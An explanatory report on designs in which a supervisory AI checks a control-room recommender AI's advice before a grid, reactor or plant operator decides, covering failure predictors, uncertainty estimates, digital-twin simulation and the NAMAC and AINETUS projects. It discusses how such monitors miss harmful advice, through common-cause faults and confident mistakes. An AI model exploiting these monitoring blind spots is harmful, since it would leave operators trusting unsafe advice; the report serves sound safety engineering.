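# Using a second AI to check a control-room AI's advice before the operator decides

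## What the two AIs and the operator each do

A small staff in a control room monitors and controls a power grid, a railway, a sector of airspace, a nuclear plant or a chemical works. Several research groups want to give that staff an AI, the *recommender*, that recommends what to do next. Some designs add a second AI, the *supervisory AI*, which checks each recommendation and reports on it before the operator decides. Neither AI can open a switch or turn a valve. The supervisory AI is meant to catch *harmful recommendations*, meaning those that would leave the plant or network in a worse state if someone carried them out.

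### The operator's job and the equipment underneath it

Power grids are a good example of the operator's work. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) is written from inside RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. RTE's operators are highly trained engineers who direct power across the lines, fit in maintenance outages and prevent congestion (a line or transformer at or over its limit) from causing a blackout. When they expect a problem, they look for a remedy mostly by hand, from experience, and try it in a simulator before acting. They can quickly change how lines connect at a substation. They can also use batteries, trim consumption by a few percent, or change what power stations produce, which can take hours if a unit has to start up.

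A remedy has to satisfy the N-1 rule, which requires flows and voltages to stay within limits both now and after the loss of any single element. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes this rule and notes that an action taken now changes which actions remain available later, so a move can look fine for an hour and still be a poor one. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, reports that operators sometimes relax the rule. They let N-1 loading run to 100–120% for a while, knowing that some failures during that time could cause an overload.

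The *protection system* is independent equipment that shuts down or isolates part of the plant when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the AIs or the operator do. On a grid, it is the relay that trips a line. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory rig at Texas A&M University that keeps protection separate from advice. The rig imitates a reactor with electric heaters and three fluid loops. An assistant that runs on a large language model turns sensor data into plain-language advice for the operators, while a separate industrial controller handles the safety interlocks. A protection system acts fast and limits the damage from a bad decision, but often by disconnecting the line or stopping the plant, which is roughly what the operator was trying to avoid.

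### Why operators might want a recommender, and why they might not trust it

The main argument for AI recommendations is operators' workload. The RTE engineers argued in 2020 that supervising everything on dozens of screens could no longer scale, because the volume of relevant data was growing 100- to 1,000-fold. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports a similar complaint from Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory in July 2026, that operators evaluate only a handful of a grid's plausible scenarios, which can number in the billions.

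Other control rooms face similar problems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes rail dispatchers who must reroute dense mixed traffic around delays. It also describes an airspace whose capacity depends mainly on how much traffic controllers can monitor, and where traffic is projected to grow 2% a year. In chemical plants, the appeal of AI is that it could help the plant recover from faults. In *OperAItor* (2026), a benchmark built on a simulated reactor and distillation column, the plant stopped 18 times across 20 fault scenarios when no AI agent intervened.

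Such a recommender raises two standing worries. The first is an *out-of-distribution input*, a situation unlike those its developers trained the model on, such as a grid with an unusual set of lines out for repair. The second is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on its absence, without enough independent checking. Koster distinguishes acting on a wrong suggestion from failing to act because no alert came. A supervisory AI should reduce errors of the first kind, but it may well add some of the second, because the operator can also rely on the absence of alerts from it.

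### The design, step by step

The grid version follows a use case in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) that has a dispatcher and one AI assistant. The grid version adds the supervisory AI, at steps 3 and 4, and the log.

1. Measurements arrive. The dispatcher follows the network at five-minute steps and tries to spot trouble a few hours ahead.
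2. The recommender proposes an action, with its predicted effect and a confidence value.
3. The supervisory AI assesses the proposal. It may estimate how likely the recommender is to fail in this kind of situation. It may try the action on a *digital twin*, a simulation of the plant or network kept in step with live measurements. Or it may put the proposal to a second language model or a set of fixed rules.
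4. A report reaches the operator, at its simplest a flag and preferably with a reason.
5. The operator accepts the recommendation, asks for more information, or looks for a different action, if need be by manual simulation.
6. The system logs the proposal, the verdict, the decision and what happened next.

The parts differ in what information they work from and in what they may do:

| Part | Works from | Authority |
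|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Measurements, forecasts, a learned or physical model of the network | Proposes an action |
| Supervisory AI | The proposal and, usually, the same measurements and forecasts | Reports to the operator and nothing more |
| Operator | Both AIs' outputs, the other screens, phone calls, local knowledge | Takes any permitted action or none, whatever the AIs advise |
| Protection system | A few readings, often from its own sensors | Trips or isolates equipment without asking anyone |

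The log is important because it provides two measures of a supervisory AI's performance. *Coverage* is the share of harmful recommendations that the AI flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound recommendations that it wrongly flags. If 100 recommendations in a year were harmful and it flagged 80 of them, coverage was 80%. If it also flagged 50 of 1,000 sound ones, the false-alarm rate was 5%. Neither figure means much alone, since a checker that flags everything has perfect coverage. When the operator heeds a warning and drops a proposal, nobody sees the proposal's effect on the real network, so someone has to simulate it afterwards to find out whether it would have done harm.

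### An overloaded line

In an invented example, two of the lines that link a windy coast to a city, A and B, each have a limit of 200 MW. Line A is carrying 216 MW, or 108% of its limit, and line B is carrying 174 MW, or 87%. The recommender proposes opening a coupler at the coastal substation, a switch that joins two busbars (the metal bars the lines connect to). Opening it shifts power onto different paths. The recommender forecasts that the flow on A will fall to 182 MW, or 91%.

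The supervisory AI runs the same switching on a digital twin and gets the same result for A. But in the simulation, the 34 MW that leave A move to B, which rises to 208 MW, or 104%. Its report to the operator therefore shows that the action would clear the overload on line A but cause one on line B. The operator rejects the switching and asks a wind farm to cut its output by 40 MW. That takes about 20 MW off each line, leaving A at 196 MW and B at 154 MW. Koster explains that this remedy, called redispatch, is usually a second choice because the grid operator has to compensate the producer and arranging it takes lengthy communication with outside parties.

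That case was easy because everyone agrees that 104% is too much. Suppose instead that the switching would leave B at 94%, and B would exceed its limit only if some third line failed. The proposal is still bad under the N-1 rule. However, Koster's operators sometimes accept this kind of risk for a time, and they have more leeway with an overhead line, which the air cools, than with a buried cable. A supervisory AI that flags every such case would be correct under the N-1 rule, but the people reading its reports might still count many of them as false alarms. What counts as harmful therefore depends partly on a limit that someone has to choose.

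In a worse variant, a faulty meter reads 134 MW on line B when the line is carrying 174. The recommender proposes the same switching. The digital twin, fed by the same meter, puts B at 168 MW afterwards, a comfortable 84%. The supervisory AI therefore gives no warning, and the operator sees two systems agree on a harmful action. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes both AIs fail at the same time. The usual countermeasure is *diversity*, which means deliberate differences between two systems in inputs, method, training or makers. Here it could be as simple as feeding the supervisory AI from a meter at the other end of line B.

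Faults like this are common enough that Tjhay and colleagues built one into their tests. Their software blanks a reading or multiplies it by a random factor, for half an hour on average, without changing the simulated grid. They tested a single AI agent this way, with no second AI checking it.

### Where the check fits in the AI4REALNET framework

The framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic whose partners include companies that run such networks. It divides an AI-assisted control room into eight functions, including working out the current context, anticipating events, helping with the decision and collecting the operator's feedback. Another function is continuously monitoring the AI's behaviour to detect and respond to anomalies, and a supervisory AI would fit most naturally there.

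The framework only loosely fits a supervisory AI, though. Its monitoring covers general properties of the assistant, such as robustness and how well it copes with larger networks, which can be assessed over weeks. A supervisory AI has to judge one proposal in the minutes before the operator acts. The framework also doesn't specify what does the monitoring, which could be ordinary statistics or a team of engineers. It assigns the compliance check separately to a regulatory officer, who assesses decisions against set indicators.

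It is clearer about authority. Of its three modes of working, the design here belongs to "AI-assisted full human control", in which only the operator carries out actions. In the joint mode, either the human or the AI may act, and in the fully automatic mode, the operator directs routines that run by themselves. A report to the operator is less useful in those two modes because the AI may already have acted by the time the operator reads it.

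### Three designs that look similar

Many recommenders report their own confidence, but that value comes from the same model and data as the proposal, so whatever makes the proposal wrong can also make the confidence value wrong. A separate model that learns to predict the recommender's failures from the state of the grid provides a more independent check. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) describes such a model, built for agents on a simulated grid. It is a supervisory AI in the sense used here, although the study did not include an operator.

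A second related design is the automatic filter. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates an agent's actions one step ahead and blocks unsafe ones from reaching a simulated grid, with no person involved. A supervisory AI can perform the same calculation, but its result goes to the operator. A filter's false alarm therefore blocks a sound action outright, while a supervisory AI's false alarm uses up some of the operator's time and trust. Grid-Agent, a system of cooperating AI agents for clearing grid violations, seems closer to the filters. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as running a validation agent, a sandboxed trial and a rollback step before it accepts a remedy.

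A colleague or shift leader can also check a proposed action. They may know that a repair crew is still on the line, which no measurement shows, and they can argue back. But they are busy and can't simulate every proposal every five minutes. A control room can have both a human checker and a second AI.

The word "supervisory" also has different meanings. In process engineering, supervisory control is the layer that adjusts targets for the automatic loops holding temperatures, levels and flows steady. In *OperAItor*, "supervisory actions" are the actions a language model proposes for the plant, so they come from what this report calls the recommender, and a separate validator checks them. Grid engineers use the word in SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects measurements and sends out commands.

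### What has reached control rooms by late 2026

TenneT's GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room, is a modest form of the recommender. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which covers nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Operators use it the evening before, when they check the next day's plan. It offers several switching plans with their trade-offs and leaves the choice to the operator. Relatively simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

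The developers held back the part that would invent new plans every day because it was slow and operators would have had to get to know unfamiliar plans each evening. The first deployment instead used a fixed shortlist, which the team would revise perhaps monthly after going through new plans with the operators. Each day the grid operator's standard simulation software, which is conventional physics software rather than a second AI, checks the recommendations by calculating what every plan on the list would do to the network. In October 2025, Koster still classed the tool as one-way assistance.

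Simulation tools have advanced faster. LF Energy (2026), the open-source foundation for the power sector, reports that TenneT's new system for automated grid-security calculations went into production in March 2026, five months after the project began. According to IT Brief UK, the system runs standard security processes at least ten times faster than before, when one European analysis had been taking longer than the time step it had to keep up with. This system isn't a second AI either, but a supervisory AI that works by simulation would need that kind of speed. But NESO, the British system operator, finds that the tools for choosing switching actions still run full power-flow calculations too slowly for day-to-day use, and that their interfaces are poorly suited to control rooms.

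AINETUS, the open-source software that came out of AI4REALNET, comes closest to the whole design. Bessa's February 2026 slides, *AINETUS*, list failure prediction as an alarm function, separate from the agents that make recommendations. The plan in the slides was to integrate the components on a machine at RTE in April 2026, with releases running to March 2027. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* mentions a related function, which alerts the operator when limitations in the data prevent full autonomy. But LF Energy's *AINETUS* page still lists the project at the "Sandbox" stage, and CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers testing up to September 2025, reports tests only in simulated grid, rail and air-traffic environments.

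American grid operators are at an earlier stage with AI recommendations, though RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* notes that AI already helps to monitor lines and isolate faults. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to use its own operations centre to evaluate AI tools for operators with Amazon Web Services.

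There is less to report outside electricity. Swiss rail dispatchers have a traffic-management system that offers routing options, and German Railway has developed an automatic dispatching assistant, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that such systems traditionally use operations research and that machine learning is still mostly at the research stage. The Texas A&M reactor rig contains no nuclear fuel, and the chemical plant in *OperAItor* exists only in software. Judging by their public accounts, none of these projects had combined a recommender, a supervisory AI and an operator who makes the decision in a working control room by late 2026.

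## Checking by predicting when the recommender will fail

A supervisory AI can estimate whether the recommender is likely to fail in the control room's current situation, without judging the proposed action itself. In the example of the overloaded line A, such a checker might have reported that the recommender has a poor record on windy evenings with a coastal line out for repair. The operator would then have known to look harder at the proposal, although the checker would not have found that the switching moves the overload to line B.

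The estimate is quick because it doesn't require simulating the action, and it can reach the operator before the recommender has proposed anything. But the warning is about the situation rather than the action, so it will sometimes accompany a sound recommendation. A harmful recommendation can also reach the operator without a warning if the recommender usually does well in such conditions.

### From recorded failures to a warning

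The method needs a record of the recommender's failures. A team mostly from the German research institute Fraunhofer IEE created one by simulation for *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*. They ran three agents through 1,662 simulated weeks on a test grid with 118 substations, repeating each week ten times with different random events. One agent did nothing, and the other two changed how lines connect at substations when a line came close to its limit. Of the nearly 50,000 runs, 39,635 ended in a grid failure.

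The team then took snapshots from the runs. Each snapshot describes the grid at one moment, including how heavily each line is loaded, what each generator produces and the time of day. The team labelled snapshots from 25, 15 and 5 minutes before a failure with the time remaining. Half of the 189,563 snapshots came from moments well away from any failure and were labelled "survived". The team picked these from times when lines were heavily loaded, so the model had to use more than heavy loading to predict a failure.

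The best of the five models they trained was LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It gives every new snapshot a probability for each of the four labels. It chose the right label 82% of the time and correctly predicted survival or failure 87% of the time. Accuracy in predicting survival or failure stayed at 87% on 6,036 snapshots from a separate set of scenarios that RTE supplied. But the model's predictions were much less certain early on. For snapshots taken 25 minutes before a failure, it still gave survival an average probability of 38%, since the sudden loss of a line can bring down a grid that looked healthy.

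Of the model's 30 most influential inputs, 16 measured how long a line had been overloaded, while the identity of the agent ranked 17th. So the model mostly forecasts trouble on the grid and only secondarily the weaknesses of a particular agent, which makes it a little awkward as a check on advice. About a tenth of the failures followed the loss of one particular line, after which no action by the agents could have saved the grid. An operator would still want a warning then, but that warning has no bearing on whether the recommender's advice is good.

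To turn a probability into a warning, someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a missed failure costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and an operator who gets a warning can avert the failure. If the probability of failure is *p*, staying silent costs *pM* on average and warning costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Warning is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed failure is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%.

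This only works if *p* matches how often failures really happen. A model trained on data like Fraunhofer's will overestimate *p*, because half of the training snapshots led to failure, whereas very few situations in a working control room do. Suppose the model outputs 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only one in 100 comparable situations ends in failure, the corrected odds are 4 to 99, or about 4%. That is below the 5% threshold, so the operator should get no warning. Without this correction, the system would warn far too often.

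Another monitor, described in *Safety monitoring of deep reinforcement learning agents*, learns from whole runs that its developers label safe or unsafe. It groups similar states together, tracks which groups a run has passed through, and estimates the probability that the run will reach an unsafe state. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how far ahead the warning should come, and prove that the rate of failures that come without a warning stays below a limit the user sets. Conformal methods set the warning threshold using runs held back from training, so the guarantee holds only as long as new situations resemble those runs. The limit covers only missed failures, so the false-alarm rate needs checking separately.

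### Noisy forecasts and unfamiliar situations

A record of failures covers only the kinds of trouble that have already occurred. Uncertainty estimates are meant to cover new kinds as well, and they separate two reasons why a prediction might be wrong. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the world, such as gusts that no wind forecast can predict exactly, and more training data won't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and it should be high for an out-of-distribution input. An operator would allow a wider safety margin for noise, but would have reason to distrust the recommender when the input is unfamiliar to it.

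A common way to estimate both is to train several models and compare them. IRT SystemX's *Theorie overview* describes a forecasting method of this type from a French research institute that is also a partner in AI4REALNET. Its developers deliberately vary the training so that the models don't all come out the same. Each model *i* predicts a value μᵢ and the noise around it, σᵢ. With *n* models whose average prediction is μ̄, the usual formulas are

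aleatoric variance = (1/n) Σ σᵢ²

epistemic variance = (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

For example, three models forecast the flow on line A. On an ordinary day they predict 180, 182 and 184 MW, each with noise of 10 MW, so the aleatoric variance is 100 and the epistemic variance is under 3. When an unusual set of lines is out for repair, they predict 160, 182 and 204 MW. The average is still 182 MW and the aleatoric variance is still 100, but the epistemic variance rises to about 323. An operator who saw only the average would not know that the models now disagree much more.

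Training and running several models takes a lot of computing. An *evidential* neural network tries to get the same information from one model, which gives an amount of evidence eₖ for each possible outcome *k* as well as a prediction. With *K* outcomes and S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the standard version uses

probability of outcome k = (eₖ + 1) / S

epistemic uncertainty = K / S

If a network assigns 49 units of evidence to each of two outcomes, survival and failure, it predicts a 50% probability of failure with an epistemic uncertainty of 2%. Its training data included many such situations, and about half ended in failure. If it assigns no evidence to either outcome, the probability is still 50%, but the epistemic uncertainty is 100%. A plain failure predictor would report 50% in both cases. The weakness is that the network learns how much evidence to assign, and training on familiar situations doesn't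 force it to assign little in unfamiliar ones.

### The 2021 competition: warning an operator ahead of failure

In 2021, RTE and its partners held a contest on failure warnings as part of their series "Learning to run a power network". *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. About 100 participants entered agents that had to run a simulated grid for a week at a time, in five-minute steps, while an automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. When an agent had low confidence in its own actions, it was supposed to send an alarm and name which of three areas was at risk.

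The same agent chose the actions and raised the alarms, so the competition didn't test a second AI. No human operator took part. The organisers represented the operator with an "attention budget". Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with less than one unit left couldn't send an alarm.

Operating performance made up 70% of the final score and alarms 30%. An agent that got through the week without a blackout received the full 100 alarm points. If it failed without a valid alarm, it lost 200. An alarm counted as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal, since the operator needs time to study the problem. For an alarm *L* minutes ahead, the printed rule is

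alarm points = 100 × (1 − |35 − L| / 25) × A

where *A* is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. The published results actually fit a slightly more lenient rule, in which the fraction |35 − L| / 25 is squared. An alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area, for instance, earned 56 points.

The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 test weeks:

| Agent | Final score | Operating score | Alarm score | Failures with a valid alarm | Alarms per day |
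|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 | 4 of 8 | 0.78 |

The winner, xd_silly, used a neural network to predict quickly how an action would change the spare capacity on each line. It searched through sequences of up to four actions, simulated the most promising, and sent an alarm only if none of them cleared the overload. SupremaciaChina chose its actions with rules and simulation and was quicker to send an alarm when an overload appeared. It also had a learned model that scored how appropriate an alarm would be, with a cut-off at 70%, which added a few points in validation runs. Because it sent alarms so readily, it had too little budget for an alarm 10% of the time, against 1.5% for xd_silly. In one January week it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and then ran out of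 budget.

In the other six failures without a valid alarm, the agent sent an alarm only 10 minutes ahead, which was too late to count. Marot and colleagues explain that such failures often came right after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line. The agent did even worse at locating the trouble. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, whereas a blind guess among the three areas would be right a third of the time.

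The alarm score is a rough measure of failure prediction, because an agent that never failed would get full marks without predicting anything. In a follow-up experiment that better separates predicting failure from avoiding it, Marot and colleagues attached a simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to a more capable one that searched for remedies by simulation. The rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive agent, but in only 10 for the capable one. When they extended the rule to simulate the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

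That gap is a reason to doubt that a simple failure predictor will work well with a good recommender. The passive agent fails for obvious reasons, but the capable agent fixes the obvious problems itself, so the rule raises needless alarms about those and misses the complicated failures that remain. The organisers thought a learned alarm model might do better.

### The failure forecast in AINETUS

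AINETUS, the open-source platform from AI4REALNET, includes learned models that predict when the recommender will fail. Bessa's slides pair this failure prediction with uncertainty modelling. The planned interface shows risk notifications on the same screen as the AI's suggestions, so the operator could see a failure warning together with the advice it concerns.

The project has worked on both kinds of estimate. According to CORDIS, it has researched evidential networks and conformal prediction for epistemic uncertainty, and has improved failure prediction with graph neural networks. These networks process the grid as a map of substations and lines, whereas LightGBM gets a list of numbers that doesn't show what connects to what. In 2024, the Fraunhofer team had suggested graph networks as the next step.

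The combined forecast's performance is still unknown. Neither the slides nor LF Energy's project page gives its accuracy, coverage or false-alarm rate. The closest published figures are the 82% and 87% from *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, which AI4REALNET partly funded. Fraunhofer IEE is a partner in AINETUS, and many of the failures in that study began when an opponent disconnected a line. But those figures are for a LightGBM model working alone, so they don't measure the platform's performance.

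### Switching to another controller when uncertainty is high

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation Based on Reinforcement* (Zhang, 2026) provides a more complete set of measurements from simulated local distribution networks, which carry power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. The study trains a controller for networks with solar panels, diesel generators and batteries. When the controller's epistemic uncertainty is too high, a conventional optimisation program takes over. The switch is automatic, with no operator involved, so the study tests the uncertainty estimate but not how people respond to a warning.

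The controller includes five or six separately trained networks that predict how an action will turn out, in terms of running costs and violated limits. Each one predicts a whole probability distribution, and Zhang runs each several times with random parts switched off to get more variety. For the resulting *n* distributions Pᵢ, with average P̄, the two measures are

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/n) Σ Var(Pᵢ)

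epistemic uncertainty = (1/n) Σ W(Pᵢ, P̄)²

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If all the distributions are bell curves, W² equals (μᵢ − μ̄)² + (σᵢ − σ̄)². This is the earlier formula for comparing several models, plus a term for how much they disagree about the noise. The estimate depends on the chosen action as well as the situation, so it comes a little closer than the Fraunhofer predictor to judging a proposal.

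To set the threshold, Zhang collects situations in which the controller did clearly worse than a reference controller, and accepts that a chosen share of them will fall below the threshold. With that share at 10%, the fallback took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the extra penalty for violated limits in the critical situations. With the share at 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. An automatic switch can trigger this often because the optimisation program then takes over, but an operator would learn very little from a warning that appeared in three out of four episodes.

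The study also compares epistemic uncertainty with simpler detectors that only measure how far an input lies from the training data. The two approaches were about equally good at telling unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones. Given one random episode of each kind, either would score the unfamiliar one higher about 97–98% of the time. Epistemic uncertainty was better at picking out the episodes where the controller did badly. Its rank correlation with the controller's loss of performance was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the simpler detectors. Its correlation with violated limits was 0.46, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the simpler detectors.

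So a detector can be very good at recognising unusual situations and still predict poorly when the recommender will do harm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, make the same point about models that interpret camera images and other sensor signals. Whether an input is familiar does not reliably show whether it is safe, so they argue that developers should test monitors on how well they catch wrong outputs.

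Zhang's results also depend on having a good fallback. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports what can happen without one, based on experiments with language-model agents. A second model predicted the agents' failures well, rating a failing run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. Yet when its predictions triggered interventions, one agent's performance fell by 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed. An intervention can spoil a run that would have succeeded. Similarly, a control-room operator who gets a false warning might reject a sound recommendation and choose something worse.

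### Few failures, retraining and confident mistakes

The Fraunhofer team had 39,635 failures to learn from because its agents failed so often. Each agent went through 16,620 simulated weeks. The one that did nothing failed in 99% of them, and the other two in about 70%. The simulated grid was unusually harsh, but no grid company would install a recommender with that record. A recommender that failed once in 1,000 weeks would have produced only about 17 failures in the same number of runs, too few to train on. Even the team's large dataset had few failures of some kinds, with only 405 linked to a surge in generation.

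A clean record is also weak evidence that the recommender is reliable. If it has handled 300 independent situations of some kind without failing, its true failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Developers can make the simulation harsher to provoke more failures, but the predictor then learns how the recommender fails under harsh conditions, which may not be how it fails in normal operation. Using the warnings also leaves fewer failures in the record, because those the operator avoids aren't logged.

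Retraining the recommender causes a different problem, because the predictor was trained on the old version's failures. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, the type of failure depended heavily on the agent. Failures after many changes to the substations made up 61% of the total for one of the active agents and 10% for the agent that did nothing. The two active agents had similar mixes of failure types, but one was an extension of the other. A small update may therefore reduce the predictor's accuracy only slightly, while a redesigned recommender could fail in ways that are missing from the predictor's training data.

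Thresholds don't carry over between models either. Zhang had to calibrate a separate threshold for every trained model because independently trained sets of networks produce raw uncertainty scores on different scales. A control room that updates its recommender would have to run the new version through the stored scenarios, label its failures, retrain the predictor and set the threshold again before relying on the warnings. If it skips these steps, the warnings will keep appearing and look as credible as before.

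The hardest failures to catch are confident mistakes on inputs that look familiar. Ferreira and colleagues note that neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, and comparing several networks only helps if they disagree. Networks trained on the same data can all learn the same mistake, in which case the epistemic variance is close to zero and the operator gets no warning. Zhang found that uncertainty generally rose when an attacker tampered with the measurements, so it can reveal some bad data. But the faulty meter on line B gave an ordinary value. A failure predictor using that reading would treat the line as lightly loaded, a condition the recommender has handled many times, and would rate the risk as low.

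## Checking by simulating what the recommendation would do

A supervisory AI can test the proposed action on a digital twin before anyone carries it out, as in the example of the overloaded line. This requires an accurate model, a correct starting state and enough time to run the simulation.

### From a proposal to a margin

A basic version of the check has five steps.

1. The supervisory AI loads the latest measurements into the twin, which estimates anything the sensors don't measure.
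2. It runs the twin forward with no action.
3. It runs the twin again from the same starting point, with the proposed action and the same forecasts.
4. In each run it finds the worst moment, when some reading comes closest to its limit or goes furthest past it.
5. It reports both results to the operator, with a warning if the action would break a limit or do worse than no action at all.

Suppose reading *j* must stay below a limit Lⱼ, and the twin predicts that it will be xⱼ(t) at time *t* after action *a*. Over a time horizon *H*, the margin is

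margin(a) = the smallest value of (Lⱼ − xⱼ(t)) / Lⱼ, over all readings j and all times t up to H

A positive margin means everything stays within limits. In the earlier example, doing nothing has a margin of −8% because line A is at 108%. The switching has a margin of −4%, with line B at 104%, and redispatch has +2%. The switching therefore has a better margin than doing nothing, although it overloads line B, which was within its limit before. A checker that compared the proposal only with doing nothing would have passed it. But checking only the limits would not help on a day when no available action clears the overload, because the checker would flag every option, including the best one.

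On a grid, the checker would also repeat both runs with each line removed in turn, to test whether the grid still meets the N-1 rule. The simulation has to cover enough time for the action to take full effect. That takes a few minutes for a reactor's coolant pumps, but a grid operator may need to look hours ahead because demand and wind change.

### Checking before the action and checking afterwards

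A check before the operator acts can stop a harmful recommendation, but it relies entirely on a prediction. A second kind of check, made after the operator acts, compares the plant's actual response with the predicted one. Although this comes too late to prevent the action, it can expose a mistake in the twin that simulation alone would not reveal.

A mismatch after the operator acts is harder to interpret than a poor margin beforehand. The twin may be wrong, a sensor may have failed, or something else in the plant may have broken since the action. The mismatch may even be favorable, with the plant further from its limits than the twin predicted. But the operator does learn that the prediction behind the advice no longer holds, which is a reason to reverse the action if possible or move the plant to a safe state.

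### NAMAC's advice to reactor operators

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) has both kinds of check. A team led by North Carolina State University developed it with funding from ARPA-E, the US government's agency for early-stage energy research. The project's final report, *Development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) System* (2021), describes it as a system that gives recommendations to the operators of advanced reactors.

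The team tested NAMAC on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a research reactor that shut down in 1994. Two pumps pushed liquid sodium through its core to carry off the heat. If one failed, the fuel would heat up, and the operator could compensate by speeding up the other. *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors* (Lin, 2022) lists several occasions between 1963 and 1970 when the real pumps jammed.

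Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, report the first test. One pump slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds into the fault, NAMAC compared different speeds and starting times for the other pump and ranked them by

margin = 685 °C − predicted peak fuel temperature

where 685 °C was the safety limit the team had chosen. NAMAC recommended taking the healthy pump to 150% of its normal speed at once.

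| | Peak fuel temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 698.8 °C | −13.8 °C |
| Following the advice, as NAMAC predicted | 664.1 °C | +20.9 °C |
| Following the advice, in the simulated reactor | 655.5 °C | +29.5 °C |

The advice was good, and the prediction erred on the cautious side by 8.6 °C. But the team accepted twins with typical errors of up to 5%, or about 30 °C, which is more than the predicted margin. A twin that barely met this standard could not have confirmed that the action was safe.

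NAMAC did worse on faults outside its training scenarios. When the pump slowed faster than in training, NAMAC sometimes predicted a safe temperature for an action that left the fuel too hot. The team had switched off the after-action check for those trials, so the trials don't show how many of these mistakes the check would have caught.

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, describe a more capable version, which works in four stages before the operator acts:

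- A *diagnosis* twin estimates the temperature inside the fuel, which no sensor can easily measure, from sodium temperatures at three places.
- A strategy inventory lists the pump settings that are available. In the main demonstration it kept 245 of 300 options.
- A *prognosis* twin predicts fuel temperature and reactor power for each option until the end of a 250-second scenario.
- A strategy assessment scores the predictions. Every second earns 5 points, 1 point or −10 points for each of three things: fuel temperature, steadiness of power and strain on the pump.

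Both twins are neural networks trained on simulator runs. This time NAMAC recommended a much gentler action, raising the healthy pump's torque by about 12%, starting 58 seconds after the fault began. It predicted a peak of 608.7 °C, barely above the normal 605.8 °C.

In this report's terms, all four stages belong to the recommender. The prognosis twin helps to choose the action, so a supervisory AI that ran the same twin again would get the same answer. Picking the best of 245 predictions also favours options whose results the twin overestimates. A useful check before the action therefore needs a different model, or at least a more detailed one.

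### The discrepancy checker

NAMAC's *discrepancy checker* works after the action, and it is the closest thing in the system to a supervisory AI. For fuel temperature and reactor power, it calculates

discrepancy = root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed values / starting value

If either discrepancy exceeds 10%, the checker calls for the reactor to shut down. In the main demonstration, the checks came 100 and 200 seconds into the run. The discrepancies were 0.60% and 0.88% for power, and 0.48% and 0.43% for fuel temperature, so the reactor kept running.

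Lin and colleagues set the 10% limit "for demonstration purposes", and it is very loose for fuel temperature. Ten percent of the normal temperature is about 61 °C, while the safety limit is only 79 °C above normal. If the twin predicts a steady 640 °C and the fuel is really at 690 °C, the discrepancy is about 8%, so the checker would take no action even though the fuel is over its limit. The "observed" fuel temperature also comes from the diagnosis twin, so an error there could hide the overheating that the checker is meant to reveal. Power is a better test in this respect because sensors measure it directly.

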